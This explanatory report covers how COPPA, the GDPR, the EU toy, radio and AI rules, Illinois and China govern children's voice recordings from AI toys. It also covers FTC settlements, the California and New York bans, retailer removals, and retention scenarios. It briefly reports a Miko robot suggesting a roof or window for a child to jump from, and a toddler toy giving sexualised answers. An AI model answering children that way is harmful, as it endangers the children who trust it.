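Congress passed COPPA in 1998, and the FTC implements it through the COPPA Rule. The current text is *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)* in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations. The rule applies to commercial online services aimed at children under 13, and to general services whose operators actually know that they are collecting a child's data. The FTC decides whether a service is aimed at children by considering its subject matter, animated characters and advertising, among other things, so a talking plush dinosaur would clearly qualify. *The Federal Trade Commission Updates to the COPPA FAQs*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, reports that FTC guidance explicitly lists connected toys.

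Data that a supplier collects or holds for a toy brand counts as the brand's own, so the rule still applies to a brand that hires someone else to process the speech. The rule covers only information collected online, so a toy that never sends a child's speech anywhere should fall outside it.

An audio file containing a child's voice has been personal information under the COPPA Rule since 2013. COPPA lets the FTC add an identifier to the rule's list of personal information only if it "permits the physical or online contacting of a specific individual". According to the FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding the Applicability of the COPPA Rule* (2017), the agency reasoned that photographs, videos and recordings met this test because of their "very personal nature". The argument is slightly strained, since hearing a four-year-old doesn't tell a stranger where to find her, but it settled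 for toy makers that recordings of children's voices are personal information.

Transcripts, which are not on the list themselves, become personal information when a company collects them from a child and combines them with a listed identifier, such as a full name, an IP address or a device's serial number. A transcript stored under a family's account therefore counts. It might not count if the company has removed every identifier, so Miko's promise to keep transcripts "without Personal Data" matters legally.

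### What a parent's consent involves

The rule requires "verifiable parental consent" before a company collects, uses or discloses a child's personal information. The company must first give the parent notice of what it will collect and why, and then obtain consent in a way that gives reasonable assurance that the person agreeing is the parent. Ticking a box that says "I am over 18" would not provide that assurance.

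Companies can get a parent's consent through several approved methods. The parent can sign a form, speak to trained staff by phone or video, use a payment card that notifies the account holder of each transaction, or answer questions too hard for a 12-year-old in the same household. A company can also check a parent's identity document if it promptly deletes its copy. Only companies that do not disclose children's data can use simpler methods, in which the parent replies to an email or text message and the company then confirms the reply. Sending speech to a supplier that only helps run the toy does not normally count as disclosure, so the makers of some AI toys may qualify.

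Parents can later inspect the information the company holds, order its deletion and refuse further collection. The company may then end the service. Even with a parent's consent, it may not make play conditional on a child giving more information than the activity reasonably needs. For example, a company whose toy tells bedtime stories would struggle to justify asking for a home address.

### The exception for audio deleted at once

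After 2013, companies asked the FTC whether they needed consent to turn a child's speech into text and immediately delete the recording. In October 2017, the FTC answered that a company collects a recording the moment it receives it, however briefly it keeps the file. But the FTC saw little risk that anyone would use such a short-lived file to contact a child, and it recognised that children who can't write yet may need to speak to a device. It therefore promised not to take action over missing consent when a company used the voice only in place of written words and then deleted it.

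The promise did not apply if the service asked for personal information by voice, such as a name. The company also had to explain the practice in its privacy policy, and it could not use the recording for anything else in the meantime, including profiling or recognising the speaker.

The 2025 amendments turned this policy into a formal exception. A company needs no consent if it collects an audio file containing a child's voice "and no other personal information", uses it only to respond to the child's specific request, does not disclose it, and deletes it immediately afterwards. It must still describe the practice in its online notice. The certification programme kidSAFE wanted the exception to cover other biometric data, such as a photograph that a company turns into a cartoon and then deletes. The FTC refused, as it explains in its *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025).

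This exception suits a toy that responds to commands such as "play the dinosaur song" far better than one that holds a conversation, because a child telling a toy about her grandmother isn't making a specific request. AI toys also tend to collect names and keep the content of what the child said, so the companies that make them usually need parental consent even if they delete the audio within seconds.

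Read strictly, "no other personal information" could exclude any internet-connected toy from the exception, because an IP address is also personal information. The FTC probably did not intend this, since it described the exception as consistent with its 2017 policy. It did not address the problem when it explained the exception.

### What changed in April 2026

The FTC published the amendments on 22 April 2025. They took effect on 23 June 2025, but companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of them. The Toy Association's *Updated COPPA Rule Requirements Take Effect April 22* (2026) confirmed three weeks before the deadline that it had not changed.

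**Retention.** A company may keep a child's data only as long as reasonably necessary for the specific purposes it was collected for, and never indefinitely. The company must write a retention policy and publish it in its online notice, stating those purposes, the business need for keeping the data and a timeframe for deleting it. The FTC estimated that this would take a company about ten hours.

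Some commenters asked the FTC to let companies keep game scores and purchases permanently, and kidSAFE wanted indefinite retention for products with lifetime subscriptions. The FTC declined, but it said a company could keep data for a set time after a child last used the service or after a subscription ended, if it had a business need and explained this in its policy. Bondu's 2025 terms, which predate the deadline, may not meet this standard, because their 12-month countdown starts only when a family closes its account.

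The old rule required "reasonable procedures" to protect children's data. Companies now need a written security programme, at least one employee to coordinate it, a risk assessment every year, safeguards against the risks they find, and regular tests of those safeguards. They must also get written assurances from any outside company that handles the data.

The rule's annual search for risks should catch an administration panel that admits anyone with a Google account, but the rule can't guarantee this. The FTC rejected requests to require every company to use encryption or outside audits, and instead let the safeguards vary with a company's size and the sensitivity of its data. kidSAFE, which certified Miko, had objected that even the written programme would be "extremely cost and resource prohibitive for small businesses". The FTC replied that kidSAFE had given no evidence for this.

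### Are measurements of a voice personal information?

The amended rule adds biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints, faceprints and voiceprints, to its definition of personal information. It covers bodily or behavioural measurements that "can be used" to recognise someone automatically or partly automatically. Some companies wanted it to cover only measurements that a company actually uses for recognition. The FTC refused because companies might then collect the data and keep it for later use. It also declined to make a general exception for biometric data that companies delete promptly.

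The FTC's 2024 proposal would have covered "data derived from voice data". Many commenters called this too broad, and some warned that it would interfere with connected toys. The FTC dropped the phrase because it could include data that can't currently identify anyone, but said it still meant to cover templates and numerical representations that can identify someone.

A speaker embedding is a numerical representation of a voice. An embedding that a toy uses to recognise its owner almost certainly counts as a biometric identifier. One that a company keeps for another purpose, such as improving speech recognition, should also count if somebody could use it to recognise the child. A measurement such as average pitch wouldn't count, because thousands of children share the same value, but it may still become personal information when a company stores it under a child's account.

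The law is less clear on conclusions that software draws about a child. Suppose a company's software listens to a boy and labels him "anxious". COPPA regulates information collected from children, and the boy never gave the company that label. The FTC said that the law does not cover inferences based on information from other sources, but it did not clearly settle whether the law covers an inference drawn from the child's own speech. It also declined a consumer group's request to state that inferences are information "concerning the child".

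### Can a company train AI on the recordings?

A toy company can share children's data for AI training if parents separately agree. The amended rule lets parents allow a company to collect and use their child's data but refuse to let it disclose the data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC defines integral disclosures as those needed to provide what the customer asked for. It says that disclosures for advertising, in exchange for money, or to train or develop AI are not integral. A company can't withhold the toy's service because a parent refuses such sharing.

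For an AI toy, this probably means that the company needs only the parent's general consent to send a transcript to a model provider so that the toy can reply. If the provider also uses the transcript to train its own models, the parent must consent to that separately. The company can ask for this separate consent during setup or later, but the consent is not valid if the screen tricks the parent into accepting.

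The separate-consent rule concerns third parties, so it doesn't stop a toy company from training its own software on children's speech. The company would still need ordinary parental consent, and would have to name the purpose in its notice and delete the data on schedule. The FTC had proposed to forbid keeping data for any "secondary purpose", but removed those words after companies asked whether product improvement would count. It explained that a company may collect data for several purposes, including improving its service, as long as it discloses them all.

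### What EU law adds

European rules on connected toys are spread over five laws, which take effect at different times.

| EU law | Applies from | Main relevance to a listening toy |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 25 May 2018 | Limits the collection, use and storage of anyone's personal data |
| Radio-equipment security rules | 1 August 2025 to 10 December 2027 | Require toys with a radio to protect personal data and privacy |
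| Cyber Resilience Act | 11 December 2027; reporting duties since 11 September 2026 | Requires secure design and security updates |
| AI Act | In stages; high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Bans some practices and regulates high-risk systems |
| Toy Safety Regulation | 1 August 2030, with some administrative parts since 1 January 2026 | Requires a safety assessment that considers children's vulnerability to digital features |

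The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides most of the rules on voice data. It treats recordings, transcripts and embeddings linked to a person as personal data, whatever the person's age, so it also protects a babysitter or a visiting grandfather. A company needs a legal basis for using the data, such as consent. Where an online service relies on a child's consent, a parent must give or authorise it if the child is under 16. Countries can lower that age, but not below 13.

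The GDPR adds stricter conditions for biometric data that a company uses to identify someone uniquely, and companies usually meet them by getting explicit consent. An ordinary voice recording doesn't fall into this category merely because software could identify the speaker. Companies must also collect no more data than they need, keep it no longer than necessary, assess high-risk uses in advance and normally report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

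The radio-equipment rules apply to the toy itself, including toys that connect only by Bluetooth as well as those that go online. They would have given regulators a more direct basis for objecting to the Cayla doll than Germany's law on hidden surveillance devices. Manufacturers can show compliance by following the EN 18031 technical standards. According to the European Commission's *Guidance on the Application of the Harmonised Standards Series EN 18031:2024*, the EU recognises these standards only with some restrictions. For example, if a toy lets the user go without a password, its maker can't rely on the standards alone and needs an outside body to assess the toy.

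The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers nearly all products with software in them, will replace these rules. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/339* (2026) repeals them on the day the act applies in full, so that manufacturers don't face overlapping requirements. Regulators can still act against a toy that went on sale before that day and broke the older rules.

The new act also covers remote processing that a product needs to work, if the manufacturer is responsible for the software, so an AI toy's conversation server should count. An internal administration panel like Bondu's is less certain to count, because the toy might work without it. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a flaw in their product. This applies even to toys already sold.

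Internet-connected toys that speak or film will face a stricter check than many other products. The Cyber Resilience Act classes them as "important" products, according to the European Union's new Toy Safety Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). An outside body must assess them unless the manufacturer has followed recognised standards or a suitable certification scheme.

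The Toy Safety Regulation, which covers toys for children under 14, adds little about privacy. It leaves cybersecurity, personal data and AI to the other laws. Manufacturers will have to consider children's particular vulnerabilities when they assess a connected toy. The regulation's introduction also mentions risks to mental health and calls for the highest standards of privacy by design, but the introduction guides interpretation and doesn't create duties.

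Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age in ways likely to cause significant harm. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's more detailed duties for "high-risk" systems. According to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026), those duties will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as toys.

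Only some AI toys will be high-risk, including those in which AI serves as a safety component and which require an outside assessment. The act's definition of a safety component includes parts whose failure endangers health or safety, so a storytelling chatbot that tells a child how to light a match arguably fits, even though it doesn't look like a safety component. Software that infers a child's emotions from the sound of her voice falls into a separate high-risk group, with the December 2027 date. That group excludes software that infers emotions from a transcript, because text is not biometric data.

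### Britain, Illinois and China

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The regulator's Children's Code, which companies have had to follow since September 2021, explains how to apply that law to services that under-18s are likely to use. One of its 15 standards covers connected toys, which should make it obvious when they are collecting data, for example with a light, and should not collect personal data while waiting for a wake word. Companies should expect several children to use the same toy and explain their use of data before purchase as well as during setup.

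The Children's Code also addresses the dispute over parents reading transcripts. If a parent can monitor a child, the child should see an obvious sign that this is happening. The code is not itself a law, but courts and the regulator must take it into account. It does not cover toys that keep all their data on the device.

Families can sue under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which they cannot do under COPPA. The act covers voiceprints from people of any age, but it does not treat an ordinary recording as a voiceprint. A company must publish a retention schedule and get a written release before collecting a voiceprint, and a parent can sign for a child. The company must destroy the voiceprint once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. This limit is probably why Miko allows itself to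 keep biometric data for up to three years after the last use. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, but since August 2024 a person can recover only once for repeated collection by the same method.

China treats all personal information about children under 14 as sensitive and requires a guardian's consent to use it. Under rules in force since 2019, a company's staff must also get approval before accessing children's data, and the company must record the access. Bondu's practice of letting its whole team read the chats would have been hard to reconcile with these rules.

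China has since regulated AI companions directly, through interim measures on human-like AI services that took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that the internet regulator published in December 2025 would have required companies to delete a child's conversations at a guardian's request, to get separate consent before using conversations for training, and to have their handling of minors' data audited every year. The draft's consent rule goes further than COPPA's because it also covers companies that train their own models.

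### A toy that deletes the audio but keeps the rest

Suppose a company sells a talking plush fox for seven-year-olds in the United States and the EU. An outside supplier transcribes each sentence the child says, and the company deletes the audio within seconds. It keeps the transcripts so the fox can refer to earlier conversations. It also keeps a speaker embedding so the fox can greet its owner by name and ignore her brother.

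| Data | COPPA | Illinois law | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw audio, held for seconds | Needs a parent's consent | Doesn't cover the recording itself | Needs a legal basis |
| Transcripts | Need consent and a published deletion timeframe | Doesn't cover them | Need a legal basis; deletion when no longer necessary |
| Speaker embedding | Needs consent as a biometric identifier | Needs a written release and a destruction schedule | Normally needs explicit consent, because the fox uses it to identify her |

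The toy fox does not qualify for COPPA's exception, even though the company deletes the audio, because the company also uses the recording to recognise the speaker. The company must get a parent's consent before the first conversation, publish a timeframe for deleting the voice embedding and the transcripts, and delete both if a parent asks. If the speech-recognition supplier wanted to use the audio to train its own software, the parent would have to consent to that separately.

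In the EU, the company would probably also have to assess the privacy risks before launch, because it would be using new technology to process children's biometric data. Its fox must meet the radio-equipment rules today, and units the company puts on the market from 11 December 2027 must meet the Cyber Resilience Act.

If the company stopped using the embedding for recognition and kept it only to improve its software, the embedding would be just as useful to a thief, but the GDPR's stricter conditions might no longer apply, because they depend on the company's purpose. The GDPR's ordinary rules would still apply. COPPA would still treat the embedding as a biometric identifier, because its test is whether somebody could use it to recognise the child.

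Visitors are a problem under all of these laws. The fox can ignore the owner's brother or a friend only after measuring their voices and comparing them with the owner's stored embedding. The friend's parents have not consented to this. The company could delete the friend's measurements at once, but COPPA has no exception for biometric data that is deleted promptly, and its audio exception does not allow a recording to be used to recognize the speaker. In Illinois, an adult visitor might also have a claim.

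COPPA regulates information collected from a child, so it might not cover a name and birthday that a mother types into the app, even though it would cover the same details if her daughter told them to the toy. The GDPR covers both cases. COPPA also stops protecting new conversations when the child turns 13, while the GDPR continues to apply.

A deletion that satisfies the COPPA rule may still leave a copy. The rule defines deletion as removing data so that the company doesn't keep it in retrievable form and can't retrieve it "in the normal course of business". Data in an old backup that staff never open might count as deleted, yet an intruder could still read it. The rule also doesn't require a company to prove to parents that it has deleted their child's voice recordings.

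## What have regulators, legislatures and retailers done about these toys?

US regulators have rarely penalised companies for mishandling children's data, and none of the three main cases involved an AI toy. In 2026 California and New York banned new sales of many AI toys, and Amazon removed most AI toys aimed at children from its site. These newer measures respond mainly to what the toys say to children. Toys should record fewer children as a result, but a toy that only stores voice messages on a server, as CloudPets did, could still be sold in both states.

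### The FTC's three main cases

All three companies settled, so no court decided whether they had broken the law.

The 2015 breach at VTech led to the FTC's first case about connected toys, which the company settled in January 2018. The agency alleged that VTech had collected children's personal information without notifying parents directly or getting their consent, and had failed to take reasonable steps to secure it. According to EdWeek Market Brief's *Provider of ‘Connected Toys’ VTech Settles Federal Privacy Complaint*, the complaint concerned hundreds of thousands of children who used the Kid Connect messaging app. The law firm WilmerHale notes that the FTC also relied on its general power to act against deception. VTech had promised in its privacy policy to encrypt most personal information but hadn't done so.

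VTech paid $650,000. That is about ten cents for each of the 6.3 million children affected worldwide, although the case covered only those in the United States. According to the legal blog Retail Consumer Products Law, the company also had to run a security programme and submit to outside audits for 20 years. The blog mentions no duty to delete data. VTech called the matter "long-resolved issues" and admitted no violation.

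The case most directly about stored voices involved Amazon's Alexa voice assistant rather than a toy. In 2023 the FTC alleged that Amazon had kept children's recordings indefinitely and prevented parents from using their right under COPPA to have data deleted. It also alleged that even when a parent asked for deletion, Amazon failed to remove transcripts of the child's words from all its databases. Deleting a recording may therefore not delete its transcript.

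Amazon also had a commercial reason to keep the audio. The FTC pointed out in its advice to businesses that children speak differently from adults, which made their recordings valuable for training Alexa. Toy companies that want better speech recognition have the same incentive.

The Justice Department, which brought the case for the FTC, obtained a $25 million penalty from Amazon. Security Magazine reports that the order required Amazon to delete inactive child accounts and certain voice recordings and location data, and barred it from using that data to train its algorithms. Amazon disputed the FTC's claims and denied violating the law.

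The third case, from September 2025, concerned location data rather than voice recordings. Apitor, a Chinese company, sells robot kits that children build and control through an app. Users of the Android version had to turn on location sharing to control the robot. Another company's software in the app collected children's precise locations, which that company could use for any purpose, including advertising. The FTC alleged that Apitor had not told parents about this or obtained their consent, both of which COPPA requires.

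Apitor agreed to a $500,000 penalty, but the settlement suspended payment because the company couldn't afford it. Apitor also had to delete the data it had collected unlawfully, unless parents consented to the company keeping it, and make sure any outside software it used complied with COPPA. The same reasoning would apply to a toy company whose speech-recognition supplier secretly kept children's audio.

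Apitor's suspended penalty shows why fines may do little to deter small toy makers. The FTC doesn't appear to have brought any case over CloudPets, whose owner had almost no market value when millions of families' messages were exposed. Even if a company has no money, a deletion order can protect children if someone is left to carry it out.

### Letters from the Senate

Senators have pressed AI toy makers more directly, but only by asking questions. On 16 December 2025, Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to toy companies (U.S. Senate, 2025), requesting answers by 6 January. They asked whether the toys collected voice recordings, biometric data or location, and how the companies stored and protected that data. They also asked whether model providers received any of it, and whether parents could completely turn off data collection and the cloud-connected AI.

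Those questions cover most of what a parent would need to know. The senators also wrote in the letter that companies sell the data they collect on children and that criminals highly prize voice data, but they gave no example of either.

Companies don't have to answer a letter from senators, but the publicity can make them act quickly. Miko took down its exposed audio files after two senators wrote to it in February 2026. By comparison, the FTC's settlement with VTech came more than two years after the company's breach.

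The FTC has also opened an inquiry into seven large chatbot developers. Several of them have put AI companions into toys, according to *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (New York State Senate, 2026), a press release from the sponsor of New York's ban. Such an inquiry gathers information and doesn't accuse anyone of breaking the law.

### California's ban

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's ban, SB 867, on 10 September 2026. The state Senate had passed it unanimously and the Assembly by 74 votes to 1, according to the California State Senate's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*. The ban takes effect on 1 January 2027 and expires on 1 January 2031.

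The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), bans making, selling, holding for sale or offering to a retailer any toy that includes a "companion chatbot". Families that already own such a toy can keep it. The bill defines a toy as a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by seeming human and sustaining a relationship over several conversations.

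The law excludes stand-alone speakers that act as voice assistants, as long as they don't sustain a relationship or produce responses likely to stir the user's emotions. It also excludes video-game characters that can discuss only the game. An ordinary smart speaker in a child's bedroom should therefore remain legal, even though the largest of the FTC's three penalties concerned children's recordings from such a speaker.

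Enforcement depends largely on private lawsuits. According to the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 867* (2026), a May analysis for legislators, anyone injured by a violation can claim their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. A parent may find it hard to prove an injury if the toy worked as advertised and nobody misused the recordings. The price of an illegal toy might count as a loss, but the courts have not decided this yet.

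### New York's ban

New York's law lasts longer but covers a narrower age range. Governor Kathy Hochul signed S.9408A/A.11144B on 24 November 2026, and it takes effect 90 days later, on 22 February 2027 (The Dispute Index, *AI chatbot toy ban*, 2026). Hughes describes the ban as lasting through 2031 (*Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*, 2026), but five years from the start date would be February 2032.

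New York's law takes its age limit from the federal definition of a children's toy, published by GovInfo, which covers products designed or intended by the manufacturer for children aged 12 or younger. A robot intended for 14-year-olds would therefore be legal to sell in New York but illegal to sell in California.

Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $15,000 a day. At that rate, a violation lasting 44 days could cost more than VTech's settlement. The attorney general doesn't have to prove that anyone was injured, which makes the law easier to enforce than California's.

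It is less clear whom she can penalise. The prohibition in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) applies to anyone who makes, distributes or sells a chatbot toy, but the enforcement clause mentions only an "operator", meaning a business that operates or provides the AI companion in the toy. That plainly includes a toy company running its own conversation service. A shop might argue that it sells the toy without providing the companion.

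An earlier version, which the New York State Senate printed in March, would have avoided this problem because it let the attorney general act against any person or business that broke the law. It also required four state officials to report on AI toys within four years. They would have examined whether toys record people passively, how long companies keep children's data, how well they protect it and who receives it.

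The final text includes no study or task force, although the sponsor's June press release still described one. New York has given itself five years to learn more about these toys but has not assigned anyone to investigate what happens to the recordings.

### Which listening toys fall outside the bans?

Whether New York's ban covers a toy depends on the state's existing definition of an AI companion. That definition, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025), doesn't mention the internet, although Governor Hochul's office described the ban as applying to toys that "use the internet to hold conversations with kids", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years* (2026).

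Under that definition, an AI companion must simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations and the user's preferences, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The definition joins these conditions with "and", so a system that lacks one of them is probably not an AI companion.

The table applies both definitions to some possible toys. All but the last are for seven-year-olds. No court has interpreted either ban, so the less certain answers are estimates.

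| Toy | Does California's ban cover it? | Does New York's ban cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI toy that remembers the child, discusses her life and asks how she feels | Yes | Yes |
| The same toy, with all processing and storage inside it | Yes | Yes |
| AI toy that remembers her but never asks about feelings unprompted | Probably | Probably not |
| AI toy that forgets each conversation when it ends | Unclear | Probably not |
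| Plush toy that stores and plays family voice messages | No | No |
| AI toy for 14-year-olds that remembers them and asks how they feel | Yes | No |

The second and fifth rows show that the bans depend little on voice data. They would prohibit selling a toy that acted as a child's friend, even if it never sent speech outside the home. A new version of CloudPets could store millions of recordings on a server and be legal under the bans because it doesn't hold conversations, though COPPA would still apply to it, as it did to the original.

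A maker could also try to avoid New York's ban by removing the toy's unprompted questions about feelings. This might make the toy less manipulative, but it would not change what the toy recorded or how long the company kept the recordings. Removing the toy's memory would do more for privacy, because the company would lose one of its main reasons for keeping transcripts.

Even so, the bans should reduce the amount of children's speech that companies collect, including what children would confide in an AI toy. Open conversation produces much more speech than short commands do. But neither law requires companies to delete what they already hold, and toys already in homes can keep recording. A small company that loses two large markets might also stop maintaining its servers while they still hold families' conversations.

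Another New York law may do more to protect children's data. In October Hochul signed restrictions on chatbot features for people under 18, with no expiry date. The bill printed by the New York State Senate covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation, so it would cover many toys that the five-year ban does not. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

One provision of the bill bars a chatbot from using personal matters that a child mentioned in a previous session or more than 12 hours earlier. A toy that asked on Monday about the grandmother a girl had described on Saturday would break this rule. The company could still store Saturday's transcript, but would find it harder to show under COPPA that it needed to keep it.

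The bill also allows a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation and lets the attorney general ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The Alexa order barred Amazon from training on certain data in future, but destroying an algorithm would also take away what a company had already gained from children's voices.

### The case for a pause

Supporters of the bans argue that companies are selling AI toys faster than researchers can study them or legislators can write rules. Steve Padilla, the state senator who wrote SB 867, wants four years to modernise safety rules before the toys reach more children. The bill's sponsor, the advocacy group Children Now, argues that chatbots use memory and persuasion to build relationships, and that young children tend to trust what they hear from something that seems human.

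The best support for this argument comes from tests of what the toys say. In one exchange described in Gounardes' press release, a tester told a Miko robot about jumping from a bunk bed and asked where else to jump from. Miko suggested a tree, a bench, the roof or a window, and added a reminder to be safe. Parents can't easily check for such answers before buying a toy, and the company can change the model behind it afterward.

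Privacy is a smaller part of the case for banning AI toys. Gounardes' release cites toys that record family discussions in the background and the exposure of Miko's files. Both are good reasons to regulate recording and storage, but they don't explain why the law should treat a toy that talks back differently from one that only records. A ban on AI toys is a simple way to prevent that recording and doesn't rely on companies keeping their promises to delete audio, but it doesn't cover other toys that listen.

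### Objections from industry

California's retailers opposed SB 867, as did the Civil Justice Association of California, a group that campaigns against what it considers excessive litigation. The association argued that the bill's definition of a toy was too broad and could cover interactive products that aren't mainly toys. It said the unclear wording would leave manufacturers and shops unsure what they could sell and would lead to lawsuits.

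Legislators partly addressed the association's criticism before the final vote by narrowing the law from products for anyone under 18 to physical products for children under 16. But they also added the word "marketed", which could cover a product that its maker advertised as a toy but didn't design as one. The phrase "meeting a user's social needs" remains vague, and a company with a borderline product may have to wait for a lawsuit to learn what it means.

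The Toy Association, the US industry's trade body, opposes moratoriums and says it prefers to study the toys. In March it announced in *AI in Toys* (2026) that it was developing "rigorous, voluntary" guidelines with its members. Voluntary guidelines could work faster than legislation and cover all 50 states, but they would depend on companies choosing to follow them, and many of the cheap AI toys sold online come from brands that may not belong to the association.

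The demand for more study also has some merit as an objection to New York's law in particular, since legislators kept the ban and dropped the report. It is a less convincing reason to leave the toys on sale in the meantime, because researchers can buy and test a toy without a company selling it to thousands of children.

Companies also face different rules in different states. By June 2026, at least ten states had enacted laws on companion chatbots or similar technology that year, according to The Toy Association's *AI Companion Chatbot Legislation Update* (2026). Oregon and Washington, for example, require chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to respond to signs of self-harm. In March, the White House asked Congress to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* reports that a bill on AI toys has been introduced in Congress and that another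 failed in Maryland.

### What shops have done

Amazon acted before either ban took effect. On 23 November 2026, child-safety groups and experts sent a letter asking Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys for children. Nine days later, Amazon was removing them. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon removes AI toys from unapproved brands after safety tests*, reports that sellers must now meet new safety and privacy rules, and Amazon says it must approve a brand before the brand can sell AI toys in its store.

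Amazon's removals included toys from Miko, Curio, Ropet, GoLabs and four other brands, according to the advocacy group Fairplay, cited in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026). AI companions marketed to adults stayed on sale, so a company could get around the policy by advertising a cuddly robot to adults and expecting parents to buy it for their children. Fairplay's Rachel Franz said a few children's AI toys had also "slipped through the cracks" and asked Amazon to make its approval process transparent.

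How well the policy protects voice data depends on privacy requirements that Amazon's statement didn't spell out. If Amazon tests only a toy's answers, an approved toy could still keep recordings for years. Amazon could instead ask brands to prove that they delete audio, or to pay for an outside security test. Few small toy makers could afford to refuse, since losing access to Amazon would probably cost them more than many fines would.

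Other retailers have been less consistent. EconoTimes' *Amazon Tightens AI Toy Rules After Child-Safety Investigations* (2026) cites a report that Walmart and Macy's had made similar moves about two weeks earlier. Tangermann's *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (2026) reports that eBay had not done so by 2 December. Toy makers can still sell through their own websites, and retailers can reverse their policies at any time.

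In June 2018, Amazon, Walmart and Target stopped selling CloudPets after the Mozilla Foundation publicised research showing that the toys still had security flaws. The public had learned more than a year earlier that families' recorded messages had been exposed.

### The inquiry in Britain

Britain has no equivalent of the American bans, but its government began looking into AI toys in November 2026. *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (Mortimer, 2026) reported that the government, Amazon and eBay were investigating a plush rabbit for toddlers that had given sexualised answers. The rabbit was one of at least 28 AI toys on sale in the UK with no evidence of safety testing, though their makers may have tested some without publishing the results.

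The BBC had found that a toy for young children responded to a conversation about human reproduction with a warning about self-harm, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Toy Marketed for Three-Year-Olds Says 'I Can't Help With Killing You'* (2026). Later that month, 52 MPs and members of the House of Lords called for AI toys to be taken off sale until they are proven safe (Mortimer, *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves*, 2026).

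Unlike the American bans, this demand has no fixed end date and puts the burden of proof on the makers. Its effect on privacy would depend on what they had to prove. Talking to a toy can reveal a dangerous answer but not an open database or an employee reading transcripts, so someone would have to test the company's servers as well. Britain's data regulator could investigate the recordings without a new law, because data-protection law and the Children's Code already apply to toys that send a child's speech to a company.

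## Which retention rules would reduce misuse?

Deleting a recording as soon as software has transcribed it protects a child from voice cloning far better than any limit of days or months. It does little against surveillance because the transcript remains, so transcripts need a separate deletion deadline. Limits of days or months mainly protect children who have stopped using the toy, who can eventually outnumber current users in a company's files. All these rules work only if the company follows them, which outsiders can rarely check.

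### Five rules for keeping audio

A company that stores recordings indefinitely keeps each one until somebody asks it to stop. Amazon's Alexa worked this way by default, according to the US Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023). From September 2019, parents could choose automatic deletion after three or 18 months, but Amazon left the default unchanged. US law forbids companies from keeping children's data indefinitely but lets them choose how many days to keep it.

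A company with a fixed retention period deletes each recording at a set age, such as 30 days. Under an idle-account rule, it deletes everything after a family stops using the toy. The Alexa settlement includes an idle-account rule, set out in the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023). Once Amazon finds a child's profile that nobody has used for 18 months, it has 90 days to delete the child's data, unless the parent objects or the child starts using the profile again. The rule barely inconveniences families, but a sibling who uses the device once a year can prevent the whole archive from being deleted.

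Under the other two rules, a company keeps no audio by default. It can delete audio straight after transcription, as Curio, Miko and Bondu say they do with ordinary speech, or store none unless a parent chooses to save a particular clip. A toy could combine the two by discarding audio automatically but offering a save button for a few seconds after a funny remark. A toy that carries voice messages has to hold each message until someone plays it, but it could delete the message after that.

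### One child, 20 minutes a day

If a girl talks to her toy for 20 minutes a day, a company that deletes nothing will hold about 243 hours of her speech after two years. A 30-day limit would cut that to 10 hours, and a one-day limit to 20 minutes.

These cuts reduce the risk of cloning much less than they seem to, because a thief who needs one clear sentence will find it under any of the limits. Twenty minutes of speech contains 300 clips of four seconds, the length used in the Fraunhofer study. If nine in ten were too noisy, 30 would remain. A longer archive does give a thief more choice, and two years of recordings are more likely than one day's to include the girl crying.

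Surveillance depends more than cloning does on how much of a child's speech is kept. If the girl speaks 100 words a minute, two years of transcripts come to nearly 1.5 million words, and 30 days to 60,000, about the length of a short novel. A month of transcripts is plenty to learn the name of her school, but it is much less likely than two years of them to include the one afternoon when she talked about her parents separating.

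### The children who have left

Suppose 100,000 children use a company's toy. Each year 50,000 stop and 50,000 others start, so after five years 250,000 have stopped. The table gives estimates of how many children's voices a thief could copy in one break-in at that point, and how much audio the company would hold of a child who had used the toy for two years.

| Rule | Children whose audio a thief could copy | Audio of a two-year user |
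|---|---|---|
| Indefinite storage | 350,000 | 243 hours |
| Deletion of idle accounts, on the Alexa timetable | About 187,000 | 243 hours |
| Deletion after 30 days | About 104,000 | 10 hours |
| Deletion straight after transcription | About 1,400 at any moment | Seconds |
| Storage only of clips that parents save | 35,000 | A few clips |

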